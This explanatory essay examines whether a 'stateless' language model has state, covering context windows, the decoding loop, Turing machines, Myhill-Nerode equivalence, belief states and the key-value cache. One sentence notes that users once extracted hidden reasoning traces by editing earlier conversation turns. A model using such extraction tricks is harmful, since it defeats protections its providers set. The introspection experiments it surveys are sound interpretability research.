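# Context windows as working memory, and the meaning of "state" in a stateless language model

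## How a language model reads and extends its context

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The text that the model can read when it computes the next piece is its context window. Engineers often describe this window as the model's working memory, a term from psychology for the limited capacity to briefly hold and manipulate information during a task. They also call the model stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next and that its output probabilities depend only on the present input.

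Describing the context window as working memory seems hard to reconcile with describing the model as stateless, as an ordinary chat shows. A user called Nadia gives her name in her first message to a chatbot and asks about houseplants. In her tenth message she asks for a label for the pot, and the reply includes her name. The model stored nothing about her in between, and her first message did not change the numbers that make up the model, yet something held her name. Whether that something counts as memory, working memory or state depends on how the system works.

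### From text to the next token

Before a model can process Nadia's message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name may be two or three. The model's output is also a series of tokens.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a series of layers. Training sets the weights, which don't change during ordinary use. If the provider later trains the model on Nadia's conversation, the new weights make it, strictly speaking, a different model.

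A forward pass is one trip of the text through all the layers. Each token starts as a list of several thousand numbers (a vector), and every layer revises the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary. In the transformer, the design behind most large language models, one part of each layer works on each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. A name in the first message can affect the tenth reply only through attention.

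Attention works like a lookup with partial matches. For each position i the layer computes a query vector q(i), a key vector k(i) and a value vector v(i). It compares the query at i with the keys at i and at every earlier position, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d), summing over all m ≤ i

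output(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j), summing over all j ≤ i

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Because the sums stop at i, no position reads from a later one. At the point in the tenth reply where a name should come next, the query matches keys near the words "My name is", and the values there supply the name. This is simplified, because real models spread the work over many layers and run many such lookups in parallel in each, but the model still looks the name up again in the text when it needs it.

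The scores that come out of the forward pass still have to become a choice. The decoding software first converts the score z(i) of each token into a probability,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

and then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This draw is sampling, and T is the temperature. Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.87, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.51. As T approaches zero the top-scoring token wins every time. Developers could once set the temperature freely on most models, but some recent ones fix it: according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the cloud company's page on an Anthropic model released in June 2026, developers must leave it at 1.0.

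One forward pass and one draw give a single token. To produce a reply, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply or hits a length limit. This cycle is the decoding loop. Write x(t) for the text after t steps and f for the function from text to probabilities that the weights define. Then

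x(t+1) = x(t) followed by a token drawn from f(x(t)).

Given the same text, f returns the same probabilities every time, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. The token drawn from those probabilities can differ, and an early draw affects every later one because it becomes part of the input. If the answer to Nadia happens to begin with "A snake plant", the rest of the reply will be about snake plants. With different draws, the reply might have recommended ivy.

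Processing the whole text again for every new token would repeat almost all of the work, so the software stores earlier tokens' keys and values in a key-value cache. It could discard the cache and recompute it from the text, but this leaves open whether the cache is also a state in its own right.

### What a chat program sends

The decoding loop explains how a model stays on topic within one reply. The loop stops between replies, and the surrounding program provides continuity from one reply to the next. Suppose a program with the standing instruction "Answer briefly" runs a shortened version of Nadia's chat, with three messages from her. The table shows the text the model receives on each call. Each slash stands for a marker that separates one party's text from the next.

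| Call | Text sent to the model | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer briefly. / My name is Nadia. Which houseplant survives neglect? / | A snake plant. |
| 2 | Answer briefly. / My name is Nadia. Which houseplant survives neglect? / A snake plant. / Does it need sun? / | Very little. |
| 3 | Answer briefly. / My name is Nadia. Which houseplant survives neglect? / A snake plant. / Does it need sun? / Very little. / Write a label for the pot with my name on it. / | Nadia's snake plant |

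On the third call, the model receives the name again, along with everything else. If the program had left out the first message, the model would have had no record of the name and could only have asked for it or made one up. The label would probably have read "Maria's snake plant" if the program had changed "Nadia" to "Maria", because the model stores no other copy of the name.

The same goes for the model's own side of the conversation. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless" and demonstrates this with a knock-knock joke, which the developer writes out as alternating user and assistant messages and submits in one request. The assistant messages need not have come from a model, since f processes them like any other text.

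Because every call resends the conversation so far, the total input grows much faster than the conversation itself. If each exchange adds n tokens, the k-th call sends roughly kn tokens, and K calls send about nK(K+1)/2. Ten exchanges of 200 tokens add up to a 2,000-token conversation, but the model processes about 11,000 tokens. Agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools such as a file reader or a web browser, have far more to resend. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) describes how coding assistants rebuild the whole context on every call from the standing instructions, all the tool definitions and the complete message history, including every tool output so far. Mason recorded 857 working sessions with 54,170 calls and 4.45 billion input tokens, or about 82,000 tokens a call. The assistants kept resending old tool results that were no longer useful, so the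 model processed a median of 84 times their original size.

### What current services carry between turns

Developers no longer have to resend the history themselves. OpenAI offers a stored conversation with a permanent identifier, to which a program adds only the newest message. A program can also point to the previous response by its identifier. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and items in a stored conversation for longer. The model still rereads the history each time, although the history is now stored on OpenAI's computers instead of the developer's. When a program chains responses by identifier, OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input. The charge is lower when saved work is available. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) announced discounts of up to 90% on input that repeats the opening of a recent request.

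Many current models write a reasoning trace to work through a problem before they answer. The decoding loop produces the trace token by token like any other text, so the model can read it within the same reply. Whether the trace remains on the next turn depends on the model and the settings, and is harder to see from outside. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, describes the older practice of carrying over the user's messages and the answers but dropping the reasoning. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the default to keep reasoning from all earlier turns. Anthropic made a similar change. According to its *Context windows*, its service strips earlier reasoning for older Claude models and keeps it for newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors. For the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, a single setting in the template that turns messages into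 text decides whether old reasoning remains, according to the documentation of Fireworks AI, a company that hosts them.

So two chats can look identical on the screen and still give f different inputs. If a model works out three candidate plants in its trace but names only one in its answer, the newer practice keeps the other two available on the next turn, while the older practice keeps only the answer, and the model must generate alternatives again.

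OpenAI and Anthropic encrypt the traces that stay in the context, so the developers whose programs send them back with the next request mostly can't read them. Both companies have recently tied each trace to the text that came before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on the newest models, the company's service checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a trace are the same as when the model produced it. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the service remove the trace and continue. The check is meant to stop outsiders from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its reasoning, since users could sometimes get the model to print the hidden text by editing the earlier conversation. OpenAI has a comparable rule from GPT-6.2 onwards. Its *Using GPT-6.2* warns that when an edit causes the loss of reasoning, answers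 can get worse and the model may use tokens repeating earlier work. This is what we would expect if the trace held results that the visible messages lack.

When a program switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the service leaves Fable's reasoning traces out of the request because Opus cannot use them. The traces remain in the list of messages that the program keeps outside both models, so Fable can read them again if the program later returns the conversation to it. According to the technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, the reasoning is lost for good only if the developer's program deletes it.

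All of this text has to fit in the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input and up to 128,000 output. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists the same figures for the newer version. Anthropic lists one million tokens for most of its current models and 200,000 for some older ones. A token is usually estimated at three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Instructions, tool definitions, images and reasoning all count towards the limit, and so does text for which the service has saved the results of earlier processing.

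A model can only guess how much space is left in its context window unless that information is in the text it reads. For a few Claude models, including Sonnet 5, Anthropic adds a line to the instructions with the size of the window, and another line after each tool use with the number of tokens remaining.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the program running the model has to shorten it. Some programs replace old messages with a summary, and chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest messages first. Under the second policy, Nadia's name would be among the first details lost, because it came in her opening message.

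### The function, the loop and the system

People use "the model" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about memory and state comes from switching between these meanings.

The function f, which the weights define, takes a text and returns probabilities. It does not change between Nadia's first message and her tenth. The function in its decoding loop is a wider unit, a process that lasts as long as one reply. Its text grows with every step, random draws affect it, and each step's output affects the next. The system is wider still. It consists of the model, its decoding loop, its tools and stored files, and the context manager, which is the part of the surrounding program that decides which text enters the window at each step. A system can last for months, and its model can be replaced during that time.

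The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", the code that constructs prompts, processes answers, calls tools and manages state. This single division is enough for building software, but it doesn't make clear whether the decoding loop belongs to the model or the harness. That matters for questions about memory because the loop is where a sampled token first becomes something that later computation depends on.

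Distinguishing the model f, the loop and the system makes it clear which one an everyday remark describes. "It remembered my name" is true of the system, which kept Nadia's first message and sent it again. "It forgot my name", said after the context manager has dropped that message, also describes the system, since f never stored the name. "It changed its mind halfway through the answer" describes the loop. OpenAI calls a text generation request stateless and, on the same page, calls the interface that handles such requests stateful. The two descriptions are consistent because "stateless" applies to what the model does with one input, and "stateful" applies to a service that stores the earlier messages and adds them to the next input.

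## What state is, and where a stateless predictor keeps it

The program in Nadia's chat sends the whole conversation to a model that has kept none of it. The British mathematician Alan Turing imagined a person working under the same condition in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He wanted to define what a fixed procedure can calculate, at a time when a "computer" was someone who did sums on paper. He pointed out that such a person can always stop, forget all about the work and return to it later, as long as he leaves a "note of instructions" explaining how to go on.

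Suppose the sum is 386 + 247. Six and seven make 13, so at the first sitting the worker writes 3 in the units column and leaves the note "Carry 1 and go on with the tens." Without the note, someone continuing with the tens would write 2 there instead of 3. Turing considered the extreme case, a worker who does at most one step at a sitting. Each note must then contain enough instruction to carry out one step and write the next note. The current note and the symbols on the paper, which he pictured as a tape divided into squares, together determine every later step. He joined the two into one string, the "state formula", and a fixed rule produces each state formula from the one before it.

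Earlier in the paper, Turing had assumed that a human computer's next move depends on the symbols he sees and on his "state of mind". Turing then replaced the state of mind with the note, which is a more definite, physical counterpart.

The comparison with a prompt is close. The weights correspond to the rules the worker has learned, and the text in the context window serves as both the tape and the note. The decoding loop's rule, which turns x(t) into x(t+1), has the same form as Turing's rule for state formulas. But Turing's worker makes each note sufficient to continue the work, whereas a transcript contains whatever the two parties happened to write. If a program drops the reasoning trace, for instance, the text lacks part of what a sufficient note would include.

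Turing's worker also sees only a limited number of squares at a glance and has to keep track of his place as he moves along the tape, whereas attention covers the whole window in every forward pass. He can change symbols he wrote earlier, while the decoding loop only adds tokens, and his tape never runs out, unlike the context window. Each state formula also determines the next one, but the loop draws its tokens at random. Turing called machines that wait for an outside decision "choice machines", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, and in the decoding loop the random draw supplies that decision.

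The same entry separates two things that people call the state of a Turing machine. The internal state is one item from a finite list, and the complete configuration also includes the tape's contents and the position on the tape. Turing remarked that a worker can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols on the tape, and a language model is the extreme case of this. The function f has only one internal state, so whatever varies between steps has to be in the text.

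### When two histories are the same state

The simplest machine with state is the finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state; a finite set of possible inputs; and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. If it is used to answer yes or no, some of the states count as "yes".

A light with a push button is initially off, and at each of n moments somebody either presses the button or does not. There are 2^n possible histories, more than a million when n is 20, but an automaton that models the light needs only two states, "on" and "off". A press switches between them, and a moment without a press changes nothing. If two histories lead to the same state, the differences between them have no effect on what the light does later. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same machine, with the digit 1 for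 a press and 0 for no press.

This definition works for machines whose parts we can list. A language model has billions of weights and no labelled states, so a definition that refers only to behaviour is more useful. John Myhill and Anil Nerode supplied one in the 1950s. Let u and v be two histories. Then

u ~ v if, for every continuation w, u followed by w has the same consequences as v followed by w.

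The sequences "press, leave, press" and "leave, leave, leave" are equivalent for the light, because it is off after both and will respond the same way to any further presses. "Press, leave, leave" belongs to the other group, because the light is on after it.

Two input histories belong to the same group if every continuation leads to the same yes-or-no answer after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a finite automaton can give these answers exactly when there are finitely many groups, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group. An automaton in the same state after two histories would respond identically to every continuation, so histories from different groups need different states. The groups can themselves serve as the states because two histories that share a group still share a group after the same input follows both.

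How much state a system needs therefore depends on what we want to know about its future. If we only want to know whether the light is on, two states are enough. If the system also has to report the number of presses, it needs n + 1 states after n moments, one for each possible total. If it has to repeat the whole sequence on request, no two histories are equivalent, so it needs 2^n states.

### One state for the function, very many for the loop

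The criterion gives "stateless" an exact meaning. We can treat f as a device that receives one complete text after another and whose history is the texts it has already processed. This history doesn't affect the probabilities f returns when it receives the next text. All histories are equivalent, so f has only one state.

In the decoding loop, the history is the sequence of tokens so far. "My name is Nadia" and "My name is Maria" are different histories, and the same request for a plant label leads to different outputs after each. So the loop has more than one state, even though the function inside it has only one.

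In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat the decoding loop as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Each state is one possible content of the context window, and each step of the loop is one move of the chain. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out to make room for the new one.

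Zekri and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of up to three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible windows. Each can lead to only two windows, one for each possible next token (000 leads to 000 or 001), so 28 of the 196 entries in the transition table are above zero. They trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 digits, ran it on all 14 windows, and filled in the table from its outputs.

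For a model of current size, nobody could write the table down. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, the number of states is

T + T² + … + T^K.

For a vocabulary of T = 200,000 tokens and a window of K = 1,000,000 tokens, the last term outweighs all the others, and the total is about 10^5,301,030 states. Printing that number at 3,000 digits to a page would take almost 1,800 pages. Recording which of these states the loop is in takes only about 2.2 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph, because each token in the window needs about 17.6 bits.

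Zekri and colleagues also proved that the chain, if run long enough, settles into a unique distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. Their toy chain took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it hadn't settled after a million. For a large model, this guarantee has little practical use. Their bound on the settling time depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. There are 10^5,301,030 full windows, so that probability can't exceed one in 10^5,301,030, and the bound becomes informative only after more than 10^5,301,030 steps.

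The chain describes a loop that runs on its own. In a chat, the user's messages arrive from outside, so the system is closer to an automaton with inputs. A context manager that summarises or retrieves text, instead of dropping the oldest token, also changes the transitions. The finite description still holds when the vocabulary and window are fixed. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) also treats transformers as large probabilistic finite-state automata.

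### A record of the past and a summary of it

If two windows count as the same state only when f gives every continuation exactly the same probability after both, then nearly every window is probably its own state, since f will usually respond a little differently even to two paraphrases. For most purposes we want a coarser definition. In the sum, the paper is a record and "carry 1" is a summary. The record contains the summary in the sense that a worker who lost the note could work out the carry again from the 6 and the 7. He couldn't recover the 6 and the 7 from the note alone, but he wouldn't need them to continue the sum.

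The context window is mainly a record. After a thousand moments, a transcript of the light contains a thousand entries. To tell whether the light is on, a model must count the presses or have kept a running answer in the text. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much of this counting it can do in one forward pass.

A summary can replace the record only if it preserves every difference that will matter. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, proves this for summaries that meet two conditions. The summary must be exact, meaning that it correctly determines which actions are valid now, and self-updating, meaning that the current summary and the next action are enough to determine the next summary. If two histories have the same summary, they will still have the same summary after any shared continuation, because it is self-updating, and the same actions will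 be valid for both, because it is exact. The two histories are therefore equivalent in Myhill and Nerode's sense, and merging them loses nothing that matters. The summary "The user wants a label for a plant" fails this test because it merges Nadia's history with Maria's.

A model with the full record in its window always has enough information to work out the compact state, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the Myhill-Nerode criterion into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Two rides that reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination are in the same state, so a model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after both.

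The models did very well by ordinary measures. Their top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a simple statistical fit could recover the current intersection from a model's internal vectors in more than 90% of cases. Yet the model trained on shortest routes treated only about 10% of the equivalent pairs alike, compared with 50% for one trained on random walks through the city. This inconsistency mattered when a ride left its planned route. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%.

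A model can look good when judged one token at a time because many states allow the same next step. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only a long sequence of further moves can show the difference between two positions.

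They also tested general-purpose models of the time on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated only 21% of equivalent sets of clues alike. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The taxi experiment's lesson is more durable. An outside observer could extract the intersection from the model's vectors, but the model's own continuations depended on the route taken to it.

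### Belief states

Automata suit games and street maps, where the history determines the state exactly. When the source of a text is partly random, a reader can often only assign probabilities to its possible states. In a hidden Markov model, the source moves randomly among hidden states and emits a token at each move. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after reading the tokens so far.

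*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the small example of a source that endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. If an observer joins at an unknown point and reads 0 and then 1, the random digit must come next, because a random 0 would have been followed by the fixed 0. If the observer instead reads 1 and then 0, two explanations are equally likely: the 0 was the random digit and a fixed 0 follows, or the 1 was the random digit and a fixed 1 follows.

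Both observers should give even odds on the next digit, but they should disagree about the one after it, which is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. So next-token probabilities are not enough to serve as the state, even for a system that only predicts the next token. If the system discards the difference between the two cases now, its prediction one step later will be worse.

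Write η for the list of probabilities and T(x) for the table in which row i, column j holds the chance that the source, in hidden state i, emits token x and moves to state j. On reading x, the observer replaces η with

η' = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

The division makes the new probabilities add up to one. Different histories can lead to the same η, just as different sequences of presses can lead to the same light. Computational mechanics, the theory of prediction behind this work, groups together all histories that give the same probabilities over the entire future. This is the Myhill-Nerode criterion with probabilities in place of yes-or-no answers.

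Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on tokens from such sources and looked for η in the residual stream, the vectors passed between layers. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear fit from the 64 numbers at each position reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs and repeated the fit, the fitted points collapsed to a single point, which is evidence that the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting.

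Their other source emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical odds for the next token. The pattern of belief states was present across all the layers together but not in the final layer alone. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched next-token probabilities poorly (0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens. These were toy sources with three to five hidden states, though, and the experiment showed that the belief states were present but not that the model used them.

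Two studies from 2026 extended this idea. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained open-weight language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without further training. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov source, written as letters such as F, Q and V. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. A linear fit could then recover the belief states, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 sources.

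They also intervened on the vectors, which the taxi results suggest is necessary. When they overwrote the relevant part of the vectors at the last ten positions with a different belief state, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the information. But Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on four representative sources were about as accurate as those of a program that looks only at the last 4 to 11 tokens. In three of the four families of sources, the fit also scored surprisingly high on sequences with little or no longer-range structure. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the part of the belief state that doesn't affect the next token influences later ones.

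Ordinary prose is harder because nobody knows its hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, he nudged its internal vectors in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, keeping each direction for about 20 tokens on average before moving to a neighbouring one. He then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear fit recovered the ideal observer's belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, and picked the right direction 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. A transformer trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction from recent words, and a smaller part comes from learning how directions follow one another.

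Transformers build something like a compact summary, at least for simple sources, but it is unknown how closely that summary approaches the ideal for real conversations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a later study in the same line of work, cites findings of incoherent state, like those from the taxi study, as a caution. The summary adds no information to the text, since the forward pass computes it from the tokens in the window.

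### Whether the text is only an input

One could object that this stretches the word "state". A calculator that receives "7 + 5" has an input, and a longer input wouldn't give it a memory. By the same reasoning, a language model that receives a ten-message transcript has a long input and no state.

The objection is correct for f alone but not for the loop, where the text is what the previous step left behind. A calculator with an "Ans" key that recalls the last result has a state in this sense. Its adding circuit receives the stored number as an input like any other, but that number is also the calculator's state. Turing drew the boundary in the same way. He let the worker forget everything and still spoke of the "state of the system", which consisted of the tape and the note.

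We can test whether a stored item carries state by changing it between two steps while keeping all external input the same. If later behaviour changes, the item was carrying state. Nadia's saved first message passes this test, since changing the name in it changes the label.

Engineers who build memory into models use the word "state" similarly. *LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes attention's representation of the tokens in the window as the transformer's inference state. It contrasts this with a second kind, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates at every token and keeps after the original text has left the window. Adding such a block to a small Qwen model raised its accuracy on questions about long chat histories from 22% to 30%. A system that retrieved passages of the old text reached 55%. A model can therefore keep state outside the text, though retrieving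 the text worked better on this test.

In software engineering, a stateless service keeps nothing about a particular client between requests, so each request has to contain, or point to, everything the service needs to answer it. The state still exists elsewhere. The web's basic protocol is stateless, but online shops can still keep track of a basket because the browser sends an identifier with each request and a database holds the contents.

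Engineers like this arrangement because any copy of the service can handle any request, and no conversation is lost if a copy crashes. One machine can answer Nadia's second message and a machine in another city can answer her third, as long as both run the same model and receive the full text of the conversation.

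## Whether the key-value cache is a further state beyond the text

The machine that answers Nadia's third message receives the text of her chat but not the key-value cache that the first machine built. It processes the conversation once, builds its own cache and computes the same probabilities as the first machine would have. Some writers on AI forums conclude from this that the cache only saves work. Within a reply, a new token draws on earlier tokens only through the cache, which holds thousands of times more data than the text. Other writers conclude that the cache is a hidden record of what the model has worked out so far.

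### What the cache stores

The cache holds each token's key and value in every layer, but not its query, because no later token needs it. A later token can read these keys and values only in the layer they belong to. In layer 5, for example, the tenth token reads the layer-5 keys and values of the first ten tokens. Those keys and values are computed from vectors that four layers have already revised, so they can contain results, such as that "Nadia" is the user's name, as well as words. The cache does not include the final scores for possible next tokens. Once the software has drawn "snake plant", the fact that "ivy" was almost as probable remains in the cache only to the extent that earlier layers had already computed it.

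No position reads from a later one, so a new token adds entries to the cache without changing the old ones. But if a program changes "Nadia" to "Maria" in the first message, the software has to recompute the entries from that point on. Services can therefore reuse cached entries only for the unchanged opening of a request.

The smallest version of GPT-2, an open model from 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, according to the configuration in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). With one key and one value per layer, each token adds

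2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers.

At two bytes per number, the cache takes about 37 kilobytes per token. Identifying one token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about two bytes, so the cache is almost 19,000 times as large as the text. For a full window of 1,024 tokens, the text takes 2 kilobytes and the cache 38 megabytes. Many newer models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values among several of the parallel lookups in a layer.

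### The argument from recomputation

The key-value cache is large, but the model's weights and the text fully determine it, so it adds no information to them. Two machines with the same weights and the same text have the same cache and respond identically to every continuation. By Myhill and Nerode's criterion, adding the cache to the description of the loop therefore creates no new states.

Random sampling doesn't change this, since each sampled token becomes part of the text. On this view, the transformer is like a person who wakes up for each token and sees the whole text for the first time. The cache lets this person skip rereading, but only because rereading would produce exactly the same result.

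Those who give the cache a larger role object that this explains where its contents come from but not what they do. While processing one token, the model may work out something that the text doesn't state, such as which word will end the next line of a poem. It can then read that result from the cache when processing later tokens instead of deriving it again. A reader who has the weights can recover every number in the cache by running the model on the text, so some who make this objection go too far when they say that no reader of the text could recover the result. But a person with only the transcript can't recover it, and a different model would build a different cache from the same words.

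The cache is like the carry in the sum 386 + 247. Writing down the carry added no information beyond the digits already on the page, but the next step would have gone wrong unless the carry was either written down or worked out again. The software's ability to rebuild the cache therefore does not show that the model can do without its contents.

Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 that replaced the earlier tokens' keys and values with zeros when processing each token. Its average error, or loss, was 5.33, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary GPT-2. This is roughly equivalent to choosing the next token from 206 equally likely options, compared with 27 for the ordinary model.

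### Deleting and rebuilding the cache

Suppose a service deletes the cache after Nadia's second message and rebuilds it when her third arrives. The model originally built part of that cache one token at a time, while writing its replies, but rebuilds it by processing all the text together. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, an essay posted on a forum, argues that this difference does not affect any component of a transformer. Each component receives the same inputs in both cases and so produces the same outputs, which means Nadia's label is also the same.

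The essay, which its author calls very speculative, also considers the possibility that transformers have conscious experiences. If they did, rebuilding the cache would repeat those experiences, so it might be kinder to store the cache of a model that had been through something unpleasant. Even if one rejects this idea, the recomputation argument shows only that rebuilding the cache gives the same result, not that nothing happens during the rebuilding.

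### Altering the cache while the text stays the same

Researchers can change the vectors stored in a language model's key-value cache while leaving every token as it was. This is similar to overwriting a total in a spreadsheet. The total normally depends only on the entries above it, but if somebody overwrites it, every cell that refers to it uses the false figure until the program recalculates.

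Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They derived a vector for a concept such as "cats" by comparing the model's internal vectors on prompts that mention it with those on neutral prompts. They then fixed the wording of a first exchange between user and model, and added the concept's vector in layers 21 to 42 while the software built the cache for that exchange. They stopped adding the vector before appending a second message that asked whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes". The first reply was the same with or without the injection, so the text contained no evidence of it.

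When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, it raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The injection hardly affected answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. This weakens the claim that the model was examining itself, since the injection may partly disturb uncertain answers in general. The evidence about state still holds, because the text was identical and the later probabilities differed. By the test of changing a stored item and watching what follows, the altered cache was carrying state.

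The effect also appeared in two larger models, although the document affected them differently. With the document, Qwen2.5-72B distinguished injection from no injection with 88.6% accuracy. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports related experiments on Anthropic's models. In the best known, Lindsey told a model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and never claimed to notice one in 100 trials without an injection. But Lindsey kept adding the concept's vector while the model answered, so this experiment doesn't isolate the cache's effect.

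Another of Lindsey's experiments addresses the question more directly. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's account of its intention therefore depended partly on vectors from before the reply, not only on the words.

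Critics dispute how much such models know about the injected content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicates the detection result in two large open models but finds that they often can't tell which concept was injected and guess, with "apple" the most common wrong answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more knowledge of some concepts. When they read the model's choice among nine concepts from a late layer, it picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time but never picked "cats" or "bread". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another explanation, by Lederman and Mahowald, in which the injection makes the existing text look improbable and the model reacts to that. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who used a little extra training to raise detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%. These disagreements are about what a model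 can report, and all sides accept that changing the vectors changes the output.

A defender of recomputation can correctly reply that the experimenters broke the rule linking cache to text, and that the injected concept would have disappeared if they had deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the transcript. This limits what the experiments show about normal use. They prove that later tokens depend on the cache as it is, but not that an untouched cache contains anything the text doesn't determine.

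Ordinary software could break the rule too. Suppose a conversation outgrows the window, and the program discards the cache entries for Nadia's first message but keeps those for her later messages without recomputing them. The model computed the later entries while her name was still visible, so they may contain traces of it. The cache would then depend on text no longer in the window. Rebuilding the cache from the shortened text would remove those traces.

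### Small numerical differences

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order in which they add several numbers can affect the result. If a machine keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Software may add in a different order when it processes a whole text together instead of token by token, or when it handles several users' requests at once. A rebuilt cache can therefore differ from the original in the last digits of its numbers.

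This usually doesn't affect the text. But suppose that at temperature zero "snake" has a score of 2.0001 and "ivy" has 2.0000. A difference of 0.0002 is enough to change which word the model picks. From that word on, the two replies have different texts, whereas before it they differed only in the cache.

Strictly speaking, a real cache does hold something that the text and the weights do not determine. This extra content comes from the order in which a chip added numbers and has nothing to do with Nadia or her plant, so it gives little support to the view that the cache stores hidden conclusions. Recomputing the cache gives exactly the same result in the mathematical function, but only approximately the same result on hardware.

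### Whether earlier tokens prepare for later ones

The cache's importance as a carrier of computation depends on what the model stores in it. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will help with later predictions, even though it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next prediction, and the results happen to be useful at later tokens as well.

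Normally, an error at one token also adjusts how the model processes earlier tokens, so the model can learn to prepare information for later use. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues blocked this influence during training, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier keys and values, but training does not reward it for storing anything there for later tokens.

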